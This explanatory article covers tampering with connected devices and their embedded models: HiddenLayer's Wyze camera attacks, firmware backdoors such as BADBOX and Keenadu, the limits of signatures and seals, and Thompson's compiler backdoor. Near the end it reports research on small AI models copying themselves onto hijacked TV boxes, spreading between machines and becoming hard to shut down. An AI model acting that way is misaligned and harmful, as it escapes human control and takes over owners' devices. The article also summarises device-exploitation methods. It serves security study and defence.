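# Tampering with connected devices and the machine-learning models inside them

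## What a connected device with a machine-learning model contains

Tampering with a connected device means changing its hardware, software, data or machine-learning model without authorisation. A connected device is equipment with at least one part that senses or acts on the physical world and at least one network connection, according to *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Home cameras and wearable heart monitors fit that definition. Phones raise the same questions about tampering, although NIST counts them as ordinary computing equipment.

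Many of these devices now run a model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data rather than rules written by a programmer. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports 320 model files on one simulated iPhone. Such models sort text messages, control when the battery finishes charging and analyse every photo in the library. The owner sees only the results. If somebody alters the software or the model, the device can look unchanged while giving false results, and in principle this might continue indefinitely. Whether it can continue depends first on what the device contains and who can reach each part.

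### One frame, from the lens to the phone

A security camera that detects whether a person is in view has all the relevant parts. One consumer model, the Wyze Cam, is unusually well documented because Tracey, Schulz and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of several versions for the security company HiddenLayer (*AI'll Be Watching You*, 2024).

The camera's lens focuses light on a sensor, which turns it into a grid of numbers. The numbers stay in working memory until later frames replace them. Anyone can change them without access to the electronics by walking past the camera with a poster.

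The camera's main program then copies the frame into memory that it shares with a second program, the detector. Preprocessing code has to resize the frame and rescale its colours before the model can use it. The model in one Wyze version takes 448 by 256 pixels in three colour channels, or 344,064 numbers per frame. Preprocessing is ordinary code, so anyone who can change the camera's software can change the model's input without changing the model.

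The model file usually contains the structure of the network, the learned numbers, a description of the inputs and outputs, and often a list of labels, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models in phones. On the Wyze cameras, the model is a block of data inside a code library, in a folder for temporary files. The maker supplies it, but any program with full control of the operating system can overwrite it.

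The model is run by a runtime, software that loads it and passes its arithmetic to the processor. Some Wyze versions pass that arithmetic to an accelerator, a circuit used only for neural networks. While the model runs, its weights and intermediate results are in memory. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that the model can be exposed at this stage even if the maker encrypts it in storage and checks it at start-up. Privileged software can read or change that memory, and sometimes so can a person with the right equipment and physical access to the device.

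The model outputs a score for each of five classes: person, vehicle, pet, package and face. Two plain settings files hold the labels and the thresholds, and the owner gets an alert about a person only if the score is above 0.5. Tracey and colleagues, who by then had full control of the camera, edited these files. They could suppress detections or make a person show up as a package without changing the model.

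The detector reports labels and positions to the main program but leaves out the scores, so the score behind a decision never reaches the owner's phone. Alerts often pass through a remote service run by the maker or a contractor, which Fagan and colleagues call a backend, and then through a companion app. Someone who controls either one could also drop an alert or invent one.

Some makers add a human check. *Cost-Efficient, High-Quality AI for Consumer-Grade Smart Home Cameras* (Chen, 2024), a talk by Wyze's chief scientist, describes a monitoring service in which a person looks at the video before an alarm goes out. This should catch false alarms, but the review starts only after the camera has detected somebody, so it doesn't protect against a detector that misses people.

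### The firmware beneath and the updates from the maker

The firmware sits beneath all of this. It is the software in the device's own memory chips that starts the device and controls its hardware, so whoever controls the firmware can interfere with every step above it. It stays in place when the power is off, and almost all electronic devices have some, according to NIST. NIST's *firmware* glossary entry defines it more strictly, as code that cannot change while it runs. Consumer camera firmware fits that definition only loosely, since manufacturers send out new versions.

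Tracey and colleagues compared the contents of an untampered camera with the firmware that its maker publishes, and the two did not match. The camera's memory chip held a section that was missing from the public download. This section contained six model files, some apparently for faces and number plates. Nothing on the camera seemed to use them, and it worked as before when the researchers deleted them. A mismatch with the published firmware is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the maker also says exactly what each unit should contain.

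The person-detection model was also missing from the public download, because it arrives separately. A small program on the camera requests a list of the files it needs from Wyze's servers, along with an address for each, and downloads them. Chen describes a cycle in which the company uses customers' feedback to improve its models and deploys the new versions automatically. Apple delivers models in several ways. Some are part of the signed operating system and change only when it does, while others arrive separately and are stored outside the protected part of the storage. In each case the vendor chooses the model and the user has little control over the choice.

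This channel is the one legitimate way to change nearly everything in a device after its sale, which makes it an attractive target. Much of the security literature sets aside attacks on the channel itself. Agyemang and colleagues assume that Apple's own deliveries are authentic, and Oesch and colleagues treat theft of the maker's signing keys as a separate scenario. These are reasonable limits for a study, but an owner who trusts the channel takes on the risk that it has been compromised.

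### How weights turn a picture into a score

The learned numbers in a model are its weights. Suppose the early stages of the camera's model have boiled a frame down to three numbers: 0.9 for an upright outline, 0.2 for anything like wheels and 0.5 for a head-like shape. The last stage holds three weights, 2, −1 and 1.5, and one further learned number, the bias, here −1.5. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds everything up:

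(2 × 0.9) + (−1 × 0.2) + (1.5 × 0.5) − 1.5 = 0.85

A fixed formula converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, in this case 1/(1 + e^(−0.85)) = 0.70. The score is above 0.5, so the phone buzzes. Changing only the first weight, from 2 to 0.5, lowers the sum to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, so no alert goes out.

A real network repeats this step many times. Oesch and colleagues write one layer as h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights, b is the list of biases, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The next layer takes h as its input. The intermediate numbers rarely correspond to anything as easy to name as "wheels", because training determines what they respond to. This is a large part of why nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its weight file.

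Even a model that nobody has tampered with makes many mistakes. In *Wake Vision*, Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) built a set of almost six million images for training very small person detectors. Their best training method reached 85.72% accuracy on the test images, or about one error in seven. A commercial camera with a larger model may well do better, but a single missed visitor is still very weak evidence of tampering.

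### Why small devices store rougher numbers

Models usually come out of training with four bytes per weight. A microcontroller, the kind of single-chip computer inside many cheap devices, may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory. Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight at lower precision, typically as a whole number between −128 and 127, which fits in one byte. This cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter and, according to *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025), the energy for the basic multiply-and-add operation to roughly a twentieth. *Person detection example*, sample code from the chipmaker Espressif, fits a whole detector with "person" and "no person" scores into 250 kilobytes.

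The conversion divides each weight by a fixed step size, the scale, and rounds. To get back an approximate weight, the runtime reverses this:

real value = (stored value − zero point) × scale

The zero point is an offset that lets the format represent zero exactly, and for weights it can be 0. With a scale of 0.018, the weights 2, −1 and 1.5 become 111, −56 and 83. Converting them back gives 1.998, −1.008 and 1.494, and the score in the example moves from 0.701 to 0.699.

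The damage is usually about that small, but *Post-training quantization*, Google's guide for developers, warns that smaller networks can lose accuracy and advises checking the converted model. For tampering, it matters more that the file on the camera is different from the one training produced, so a team that tests only the original has not tested the file it ships.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. According to NIST's *Digital Fingerprint* entry, changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If the maker publishes the hash of the approved model, an inspector can compute the hash of the copy on a camera and compare the two.

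Comparing hashes tests whether the bytes are the same, not whether the model behaves the same. Oesch and colleagues show that one can reorder the neurons in a layer, and rescale them by positive factors, without changing what the network computes, as long as the next layer undoes the change. In the camera example, listing the wheels before the outline, and their weights in the same new order, gives the same 0.85 but a different hash. A matching hash also gives no assurance if the approved file was already bad.

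A bare hash also has to come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the announced hash as well. A digital signature deals with this by having the maker sign the file with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, which the device can carry from the factory. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature protects the origin and integrity of data, but not its confidentiality. The US standard for signatures, also from NIST, lists software distribution among the intended uses. Secure boot, which checks each piece of software before it runs, and remote attestation, a signed report of what a device has loaded, both build on these tools.

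A valid signature identifies who released a model. If the maker unknowingly signs a model that contains a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that somebody planted), the model will still pass every signature check.

### What an attacker may want, and from where

Security specialists distinguish three properties. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read private data, such as the video or the model's weights. Integrity means nobody makes unauthorised changes to the inputs, the model, the program or the results. Availability means the device keeps working at a useful speed.

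A device can lose confidentiality, integrity or availability and keep the other two. Intruders gained access to 150,000 live Verkada cameras in 2021, according to Oesch and colleagues. A camera can keep detecting people correctly while a stranger watches through it, in which case it has lost only confidentiality. A loss of availability is usually easy to notice, because the app shows a dead camera or the battery drains. A device that has lost integrity may run smoothly while giving wrong answers.

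Huang and colleagues sort attackers by the point at which they act.

An input-level attacker controls only what the model is shown. Tracey and colleagues held a photograph of a car in front of a person, and the camera reported no person and a vehicle with a score of 0.87. With a photograph of a dog, the person scored 0.45, just under the threshold for an alert. Small changes in distance or angle could make the trick fail. Huang and colleagues rate this kind of attacker as the less practical kind, because a phone's owner normally decides where to point its camera. I would not apply that judgement to security cameras, because they are meant to film people the owner did not choose.

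A model-level attacker can access the model file to copy it or change its weights or structure. The altered model can give wrong answers on ordinary inputs, so the attacker does not need to craft special ones.

An execution-level attacker watches or disturbs the program while it runs, for example by reading the decrypted model out of memory or inferring its structure from the chip's power use. This is fairly practical on a device the attacker owns and has wired up for the purpose, but much harder on someone else's device while it is in use.

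### In strangers' hands

If the camera sent every frame to a data centre, the weights would stay on the maker's servers, and an attacker would have to break in there to change them. Makers have good reasons to run the model on the device instead. It answers faster, works without a connection and keeps private pictures at home. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, even counts running the model locally as a security gain, because it reduces exposure to attacks over the network.

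Once a model is on a device, its maker no longer decides who handles it. Anyone can buy the camera, open it, read its storage and measure its power use for as long as they like. The model is often unencrypted as well. Agyemang and colleagues could read learned numbers in 368 of the 1,137 model files and related items that they collected from Apple's systems. Makers also tend to ship identical copies, so what an attacker learns from one device applies to the others. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 iPad model files in one format with the iPhone versions, and all 22 matched bit for bit.

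Huang and colleagues therefore consider model-level attacks often the more practical kind, but they caution against reading too much into this. These attacks are easier mostly because attackers can work on their own copy of the model, and changing the model in their own camera doesn't deceive anyone else. To deceive another owner, an attacker still has to get the change into that person's device through its software, its update channel or unsupervised physical access to the hardware.

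## How the software and firmware of a device are altered

To alter a device, an attacker needs a point of access and a weakness at that point. The point of access may be a port on the circuit board, the home network, the manufacturer's update service or the factory. Oesch and colleagues rank attackers roughly by the access they require. Those with the least access can only choose inputs and observe the results. Others control some of the software or have physical access to the device, and the best equipped can open its chips in a laboratory.

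An intruder can take control of a device without altering its firmware, by running code that exists only in working memory. That code disappears when the power goes off, whereas altered firmware runs again every time the device starts.

### Ports and memory chips

Circuit boards often have connections that engineers use for testing and repair. If the maker leaves them working in the finished product, anyone who opens the case may be able to read the software or issue commands. Reading the memory chip directly takes more effort but does not require those connections to work. In 2024, the Wyze Cam V4 was new and its maker had not yet published the firmware, so Tracey and colleagues removed the chip and read it with a chip programmer and free software. They practised on an older model first because they had several of those and only one V4.

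The chip was vulnerable because it stored its contents in a form that Tracey and colleagues could read. They did not write anything back. Writing to the chip would take equipment similar to that used to read it, and the camera would run altered firmware unless it checked its firmware at start-up.

An attacker rarely gets hours alone with a camera inside someone's home, but roadside Flock cameras and casino card shufflers are easier to reach. Some physical attacks also take much less time because they exploit flaws in the code that handles a USB stick or a setup screen. *Never gonna print you up!* (Dixken, 2026) reports such flaws in a 3D printer's code for reading USB sticks.

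### Passwords and flaws on the network

An attacker can log in to a device if its default password, which the maker sets at the factory, is the same on every unit or easy to guess. Oesch and colleagues list the lack of unique and complex passwords among the failures behind the 2021 Verkada break-in, in which the intruders also obtained customers' Wi-Fi credentials.

Giving every device its own password helps only if outsiders cannot work it out. The security company STAR Labs, in *Breaking Into a Brother (MFC-J1010DW)* (2025), showed that one printer's default administrator password could be derived from its serial number, which anyone on the network could get without logging in.

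Other weaknesses let an attacker skip the login. In a command injection, the device pastes text from outside into a command for its operating system, and part of the text runs as a separate command. In a buffer overflow, a program copies text into a space that is too small, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of the code to run next, the sender of the text can choose which code runs. The Wyze cameras had a command injection flaw. The Brother printer had a buffer overflow, and so did the Prusa MK4S, the 3D printer that Dixken examined.

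The Prusa printer's programmers assumed that the path to a file would never exceed 104 bytes. They had written a check for this, but it was a development check of the kind that compilers leave out of release versions. An overlong path sent through Prusa Connect, the online service for managing the printer, therefore overwrote a pointer, and the printer ran Dixken's code. The firmware was genuine and carried Prusa's signature throughout, but a signature does not protect against flaws in the signed code.

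### Updates and the servers that send them

Updates are designed to replace firmware, so a device that does not check where an update came from will install an attacker's version as readily as the maker's. Some makers have added this check only recently. Prusa's change log for its HT90 printer lists vendor-signed firmware, intended to keep out malicious third-party firmware, as a new feature in June 2026 (Prusa, 2026).

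A device that checks signatures may still accept old firmware, because the maker's signature on it stays valid. Unless the device also blocks downgrades, an attacker can bring back a flaw that the maker has already fixed. STAR Labs, for example, could install outdated, vulnerable firmware on the Brother printer over the network without a password.

Someone who takes over an update server can reach every device that trusts it. If the devices check signatures and the maker keeps the signing key elsewhere, the intruder cannot install new firmware through the server alone, but may still be able to send commands. In a similar incident in early 2024, a third party used a flaw in the messaging server of Anycubic, another maker of 3D printers, to reach customers' printers and leave a warning file on them, according to the security company Bitdefender. The intruder claimed to have sent the file to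 more than 2.9 million machines. The file was harmless and nobody reported altered firmware, but the updates Anycubic released that March also fixed a problem that could have deleted firmware files (Anycubic, 2024).

Attackers can also defeat signing by compromising firmware before it is signed. In February 2026 the security company Kaspersky described Keenadu, a backdoor in the firmware of Android tablets from several brands. (In ordinary device software, a backdoor is a hidden way in for whoever planted it.) The infected files carried valid digital signatures, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, and some had reached tablets through an official update. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had not broken into the update server. According to Sophos, they got in during the build, when a maker combines its own and its suppliers' code into finished firmware. The malicious code was disguised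 as code from the chipmaker MediaTek. The firmware was signed after the build, so the signature covered the backdoor too.

Kaspersky counted more than 13,700 infected tablets and thought the suppliers might not have known about the infection, according to InCyber. The earliest infected firmware from one brand, Alldocube, dates from August 2023, about two and a half years before the backdoor was publicly disclosed.

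### Infected before the sale

BADBOX 2.0 is a much larger case of the same kind. It is a botnet, a group of devices that outsiders control without their owners' knowledge. HUMAN Security, a company that fights advertising fraud, describes the devices in *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (2025) as cheap, off-brand tablets, TV boxes, projectors and car entertainment systems. All were made in mainland China and ran the open-source version of Android without Google's certification. The company saw related traffic from 222 countries and territories, and more than a third of the infected devices it observed were in Brazil.

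Some devices left the factory with the backdoor installed. Others downloaded it from the operators' server when first switched on. On the rest, owners installed it with one of more than 200 apps from unofficial app stores, many of them copies of popular apps with the backdoor added. The operators could then send more programs to any of these devices. Some programs loaded advertisements in invisible windows and clicked on them. Others let the operators sell access to the owner's internet connection, which makes criminal traffic appear to come from an ordinary home.

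Estimates of the size of the BADBOX 2.0 botnet vary widely. HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* gives a figure of more than a million devices in January 2025, compared with 74,000 for the first BADBOX. The FBI referred to millions that June, and in July Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the number at over 10 million. Different counting methods probably explain at least as much of the gap as new infections over those six months.

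When a device is sold with malicious software already installed, the manufacturer may be careless, deceived or guilty. Arntz (2026), in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*, reports that the company Videostrong planted the backdoor itself and sold access to the botnet. Major retailers' sites carry compromised devices as well as obscure web shops. Krebs (2025), in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, found boxes called Superbox on sale through Best Buy and Walmart for around $400, with software that relays other people's traffic through the buyer's network.

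The infected products did what their buyers wanted. HUMAN notes that a screen-casting app with the backdoor still cast the screen, which made it harder for an ordinary user to notice anything. BADBOX 3.0, the successor that HUMAN disclosed on 18 November 2026, worked in a similar way. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) describes the same trade in home connections. *BadBox 3.0* (Ernicke) explains that the boxes also played advertisements that never appeared on the television, and sometimes gave advertisers the name of a real streaming app that was not running. At the peak, HUMAN recorded about 40 billion advertising requests a day. The false information went to advertisers, while owners saw a correct picture and knew nothing of the rest. This is good evidence that altered firmware can do hidden work on a very large scale, but weaker evidence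 that anyone uses such access to give owners false results.

### Why a factory reset may not help

A factory reset deletes what the owner has added, such as accounts, settings and downloaded apps. It leaves the system software in place because the device needs it to start. The reset routine is itself part of that software. If the system software has been altered, the device will still be infected after the reset.

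NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, calls BADBOX 2.0 practically impossible to remove, because the backdoor is in firmware that nobody can rewrite without the manufacturer's help. HUMAN also found a component designed to prevent removal. On devices that download the backdoor when first switched on, a reset could well trigger the download again, since the device would behave like a new one and contact the operators' server.

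The location of the altered code within the system also matters. The first BADBOX and Keenadu both altered a library that every Android app needs to run. According to Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers*, Keenadu also injected itself into the process from which Android starts all apps, so each app had a copy of the backdoor in its memory from launch. Deleting a suspicious app would not remove the backdoor, because other apps would still load it.

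Other changes are much less durable. A reset should remove an infected app installed from an unofficial store, unless the app has used its privileges to write itself into the system. When Tracey and colleagues deleted the Wyze camera's detector files and ran its download program, the program fetched new copies. An attacker who altered only the model could lose the change the next time the program fetched new files. To keep it, the attacker would also have to control the download program, which again means altering something deeper in the system.

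A backdoor that depends on regular contact with its operators' servers can also stop being useful to them while it remains on the device. In December 2024 the German government diverted traffic meant for the first BADBOX's control servers, which cut many infected devices off from new instructions without removing the backdoor from any of them. HUMAN discovered BADBOX 2.0 by watching what remained of that server network.

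### From a Wi-Fi name to the person detector

HiddenLayer's work on Wyze cameras, now more than two years old, started with gaining access to the device and reached the model's decisions. For an older camera, the V3, Tracey and colleagues could use tools that other people had published. The V3 Pro took more work. They started with its log files, which the camera encrypted with a key that was the same on every model they checked. The decrypted logs contained a system command that included the name of the owner's Wi-Fi network.

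The Wyze camera put the network name its owner entered during setup into a command without checking it, so Tracey and colleagues made up a network name that contained a command of their own. They entered it in the Wyze app, which turned it into a QR code, and held the code up to the camera. The camera ran their command with full privileges.

Wyze fixed this flaw in January 2024, before the researchers could report it, and they continued their work on a camera they had not updated. In March, Wyze released the V4 with the same flaw. This time the researchers reported it, and Wyze fixed it again. Both fixes stopped intruders from using this flaw to get in, but Tracey and colleagues do not mention any new protection for the settings files they had edited to suppress detections. An intruder who got in another way might still be able to suppress detections in the same way.

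After gaining full control of the camera, the researchers studied its detector by intercepting the messages between the detector and the camera's main program. This let them submit any picture and read the scores that the owner never sees. They could not run the detector on an ordinary computer because it depends on an accelerator chip that no available software could imitate. They also wrote a program for the camera, which ran but put its boxes in the wrong places.

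With this arrangement they covered parts of pictures and watched the scores change. A face alone did not set off a person alert. In the test where a photograph of a car hid a person from the detector, digitally blanking out the car brought the person's score back to 0.82, so the car had suppressed it. They also used the scores to choose pictures to print, but judged the printed versions too unreliable for a real attack. Their edits to the settings files had worked, so on this camera, controlling the software was a far more dependable way to deceive the owner than attacking the model through the lens.

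### What AI has done to the cost

The Wyze work took four skilled security researchers. Yannick Dixken, a freelance engineer who does security research as a hobby, had never written low-level code for the type of processor in the Prusa printer. In August 2026 Dixken spent a week on the printer's firmware using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and a fuzzer, which feeds software huge numbers of garbled inputs to see what breaks. This work produced 14 findings covering roughly 23 defects, including the one that gave control of the main controller.

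Dixken confirmed three of those findings on the printer itself. The evidence for the other 11 comes from a tool that catches memory errors or from reading the source code. Dixken sent Prusa the ten less certain findings in a separate package so that the company would not trust them too much or dismiss the strong ones because of them.

The hardest part was finding a place in the code where the overflow could redirect the program. Only one of many candidates worked. Ruling out the others was mostly mechanical, so Dixken could give that work to the AI and check the results. The AI probably saved the most effort here, because tedium used to protect a lot of obscure firmware. It is hard to tell from one case how much effort it saved. Dixken had years of practice in hacking contests and could read Prusa's source code, which a closed product would not have allowed, and nobody repeated the week's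 work without the AI.

A cheaper search for flaws matters more if software can also break in. The research lab CleverHans built a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, using only small, free AI models. It could find each machine's weak points, including newly reported flaws and reused passwords. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, asked whether an AI model could copy itself onto the cheap devices it had taken over and run there, with no data centre that anyone could switch off.

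The researchers tested parts of this separately. First they themselves split a version of Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters (learned numbers), across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran very slowly, at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 23 a minute, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. In another test, a model with nine billion parameters had to get a second model running on unfamiliar hardware, and succeeded on eight of nine types.

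The test of spreading used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. According to 华尔街见闻, the model that GLM-5.2 installed on them was a smaller one, with only eight billion parameters. When smaller models attempted the spread themselves, they managed individual steps, but none completed the sequence, including those small enough for the TV boxes. Leaving notes for later copies raised small models' success at the setup task from 45% to as much as 84%.

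Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. They think small self-copying models may be possible soon after, and expect them to spread slowly, doubling in number every few days, and to be hard to shut down.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected in Nolan's article that the experiment was set up to succeed. The researchers' software started the AI programs and instructed them to spread, and the target machines required no login. He is right about the login, so the test shows little about whether these models could break into a well-maintained phone. This limitation matters less for off-brand TV boxes. A botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly these boxes and cheap routers. Kurtzer's objection to the instruction is weaker, since a criminal could give the same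 one.

Adapting to unfamiliar hardware may turn out to matter more than the copying. The operators of BADBOX 2.0 kept separate versions of their backdoor for particular apps and device models. A program that could adapt to each new device would make those separate versions unnecessary, and owners would lose some of the protection they get from the variety of cheap electronics.

### Who has the access

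Several of these demonstrations needed access that a stranger would not normally have. HiddenLayer had physical access to its cameras. To attack the Prusa printer, someone would have to control a service that the printer uses or intercept its traffic (Stevenson, 2026, *AI Hacking Has Arrived In The 3D Printing Industry*). The need for such access is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to deceive one particular household, and an updated camera behind a locked door is a poor target.

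The need for physical access is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who gets in before the sale or through a shared service. The people behind BADBOX 2.0 didn't have to go near anyone's home, because buyers brought the devices home themselves. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker can also use the firmware and communication protocols from one captured device to prepare attacks on the others.

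HUMAN found that the operators of BADBOX 2.0 could load any program they liked onto infected devices, which gave them enough control to interfere with what the devices showed their owners. The recorded uses were advertising fraud, fake accounts, data theft and the sale of access to owners' home internet connections. All of these make money without deceiving owners about what is on the screen, so the operators were limited by motive rather than access.

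Defenders can use the same AI tools. Dixken gave Prusa the scripts and test set-up along with the findings, so that its developers could repeat the work. Prusa had fixed every finding by the time the article came out. A maker can run such tests before release, when outsiders have nothing to attack yet. It then has to deal with the results, and Dixken admits that the volume of material caused Prusa trouble even after a lot of tidying.

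This works for a company that wants to fix its products and can get the fixes onto them. Wyze fixed its flaw but then shipped its next camera with the same one, and the researchers' own V3 Pro remained vulnerable because they had not installed the update. Buyers of a Videostrong box had no one at the manufacturer protecting them. NCSC-FI advises taking a device out of use if its maker offers no patch.

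## Why altered software can go unnoticed when a broken seal would not

Owners can repair or throw away a compromised device only once they know about the tampering. A seal on a medicine bottle or shipping container is supposed to reveal tampering. Software has no obvious equivalent, which is the main reason to think someone could use an altered device for years without knowing it had been changed.

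### Vaults, alarms and seals

Tamper resistance makes tampering slow and difficult. Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* compares it to a bank vault and gives the thick steel case of a cash machine as an example. A vault doesn't alert its owner to a break-in, so if intruders work neatly and put back whatever they took out, the owner may never find out.

With tamper detection, a device senses an attempt while it is happening and can then defend itself, as the chipmaker Microchip explains in *Tamper Detection*. A device with no guard nearby may erase its secret keys in response.

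Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, defines tamper evidence as design that aims to make tampering cause an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. Weingart mentions white paint that bleeds red when scratched. The paint doesn't prevent tampering, and it is useful only if someone checks it later.

The terms for detecting tampering are not settled. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory that studies seals uses "tamper detection" for discovery after the fact and "intrusion detection" for an immediate alarm, according to Security Laboratories' *new approaches to tamper and intrusion detection for safeguards and transport security*. A buyer who sees "tamper detection" on a data sheet should find out which meaning applies, because an alarm that nobody hears may leave no trace to find later.

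### The argument for invisible tampering

A torn seal stays torn, and anyone who knows what an intact one looks like can see the damage. The argument that altered software is harder to notice depends on three premises.

1. Changed bits show no wear or damage. A memory chip with altered firmware looks the same as one with the original.
2. The owner learns about the device through the software that somebody has changed. The version number on a camera's settings screen, for instance, comes from the camera's own firmware.
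3. Ordinary use and testing cover few of the possible inputs. The Wyze camera's model takes 344,064 numbers per frame. If each can have 256 values, the number of possible frames has more than 828,000 digits.

If all this is right, the owner may never notice that the software was altered, but that doesn't mean nobody could find out.

### How well seals really work

A seal exposes tampering only if the tampering breaks it and somebody notices. New Jersey relied on seals to protect its voting machines from altered software, but they helped little, according to *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011). Replacing one of the three memory chips that held a machine's vote-counting program was enough to make it miscount, and the job took less than seven minutes. Appel, who had never picked a lock, learned to open the cabinet in an average of 13 seconds. The machines stood unattended in schools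 and church basements for days around each election.

During a lawsuit over the machines, the state proposed one set of seals after another. Appel defeated a steel cable seal in 50 seconds on his first attempt with a real machine. It took two minutes to lift a tape seal with a heat gun and a razor blade, though the tape should have displayed "VOID". In court, Appel removed and replaced every seal in the third set in under 45 minutes. The judge wrote that most looked unaltered and a few showed minimal damage. Appel was an expert witness for the side suing the state, but the judge watched the demonstration and handled the seals.

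The inspections were worse than the seals. Poll workers were supposed to write down each seal's serial number when they cut it off, but in a sample of 50 reports from the February 2008 primary, only half included a serial number. Observers visited five polling places that November and found seals left on the floor in two.

New Jersey was not unusually careless in choosing seals. Johnston's *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) reports that the Los Alamos group he led studied 244 seal designs, 46 of them in use for nuclear safeguards, and defeated them all. The fastest attack on each seal took a practised person 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack time. An earlier study, Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, had the same result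 with 94 seals.

These figures need careful interpretation because defeating a seal means fooling an inspector, and the group often had no inspector to test its attacks on. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, describes the evidence for 393 attacks. Rigorous blind tests confirmed 7% of them, and informal tests another 7%. For 22%, seal users watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work. For 30%, a briefing convinced them, and for the remaining 34% the group relied on its own judgement. The times are probably a good guide to how quickly a seal can be taken off and put back on, but a weaker guide to how often a well-trained inspector would miss the attack.

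Another of the group's tests suggests that inspectors would miss a lot of tampering. An undergraduate tampered with some food and medicine packages using ordinary tools, and 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference did no better than guessing when they tried to identify which ones.

About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes to how people install and check the seals, so Johnston does not conclude that seals are useless. One countermeasure is to give inspectors an untouched seal for comparison. Few inspectors had one.

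### What a hash adds, and what it misses

A file is much easier to compare with a reference copy than a seal is. Comparing hashes reveals a change of even one bit, so the inspector doesn't need a trained eye. An official could have taken the chips out of a New Jersey machine, read them with separate equipment and compared hashes. If done properly, this would have checked the software far better than looking for marks on tape.

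The absence of wear still matters because a hash describes a file only at the moment someone computes it. If an attacker alters a camera's firmware for a week and then restores the original, the hash will match, whereas a torn seal can show the tampering even after it has ended.

Johnston's group designed seals that avoid this by storing what it calls anti-evidence, a secret value showing that nobody has yet opened the container. The seal holds this value when the inspector installs it and erases the value as soon as it senses an intrusion. An intruder then has no damage to repair and can only guess the missing value. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 65,536 for a two-byte value and about 1 in 4.3 billion for a four-byte value.

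Bits can change without leaving a physical mark, which is useful here because a properly erased secret leaves nothing to copy. Erasure can fail, though. Weingart notes that some memory chips keep their contents for seconds to hours without power if an attacker cools them. The seal must also detect the intrusion, and a sensor on the case will not detect an attack over the network.

The larger weakness of a hash is that something trustworthy must compute it. If an inspector asks the camera for the hash of its own firmware, altered firmware can return the approved value.

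### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, describes a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code a processor runs. He argues in three stages that the backdoor survives even if every line of source code is clean.

Thompson starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can include any amount of extra material, which it also copies.

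The next stage works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. In C, the characters \n stand for a new line, and the compiler has to turn them into the right code number. Its source code can in effect define \n as \n, without giving the number, because the existing compiled version already contains it. To add \v, for a vertical tab, a programmer has to write the number 11 into the source code once and compile it. The programmer can then replace 11 with \v, which removes the number from the source code, but each compiled version passes it on to the next.

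In the last stage Thompson uses the same trick to hide an attack. He adds code to the compiler that recognises the login program and makes it accept an extra password that he knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would spot this, so he makes a second addition that recognises the compiler and inserts both additions when it is compiled. Thompson compiles this version once, installs it and deletes both additions from the source code. From then on, compiling the compiler's clean source code produces another compiler with both additions, and compiling the clean login program produces one that accepts the extra password.

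This was a working program. Russ Cox ran it from Thompson's code in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023).

Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code written by others, however carefully they read the source. Checking a device with a compromised tool may therefore reveal nothing, even if the person using it does everything right. He expected such attacks to be harder to find in lower-level code, and thought a well-made one in the processor's built-in code would be almost impossible to detect.

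Attackers have since targeted programmers' tools in practice. wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) lists attacks involving two tools for building programs, Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015. In both cases, honest programmers produced infected programs from their own clean code. The Keenadu attackers exploited the same weakness by getting into tablet firmware before the maker signed it.

Diverse double-compiling, a method David A. Wheeler developed in detail, can catch Thompson's compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave as the source code specifies, although its bytes will differ from the suspect's. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again, and compares the result with what the suspect compiler produces from that source. If the suspect compiler has not been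 tampered with, the two files should match bit for bit. If it inserts a backdoor and the second compiler does not, they will differ.

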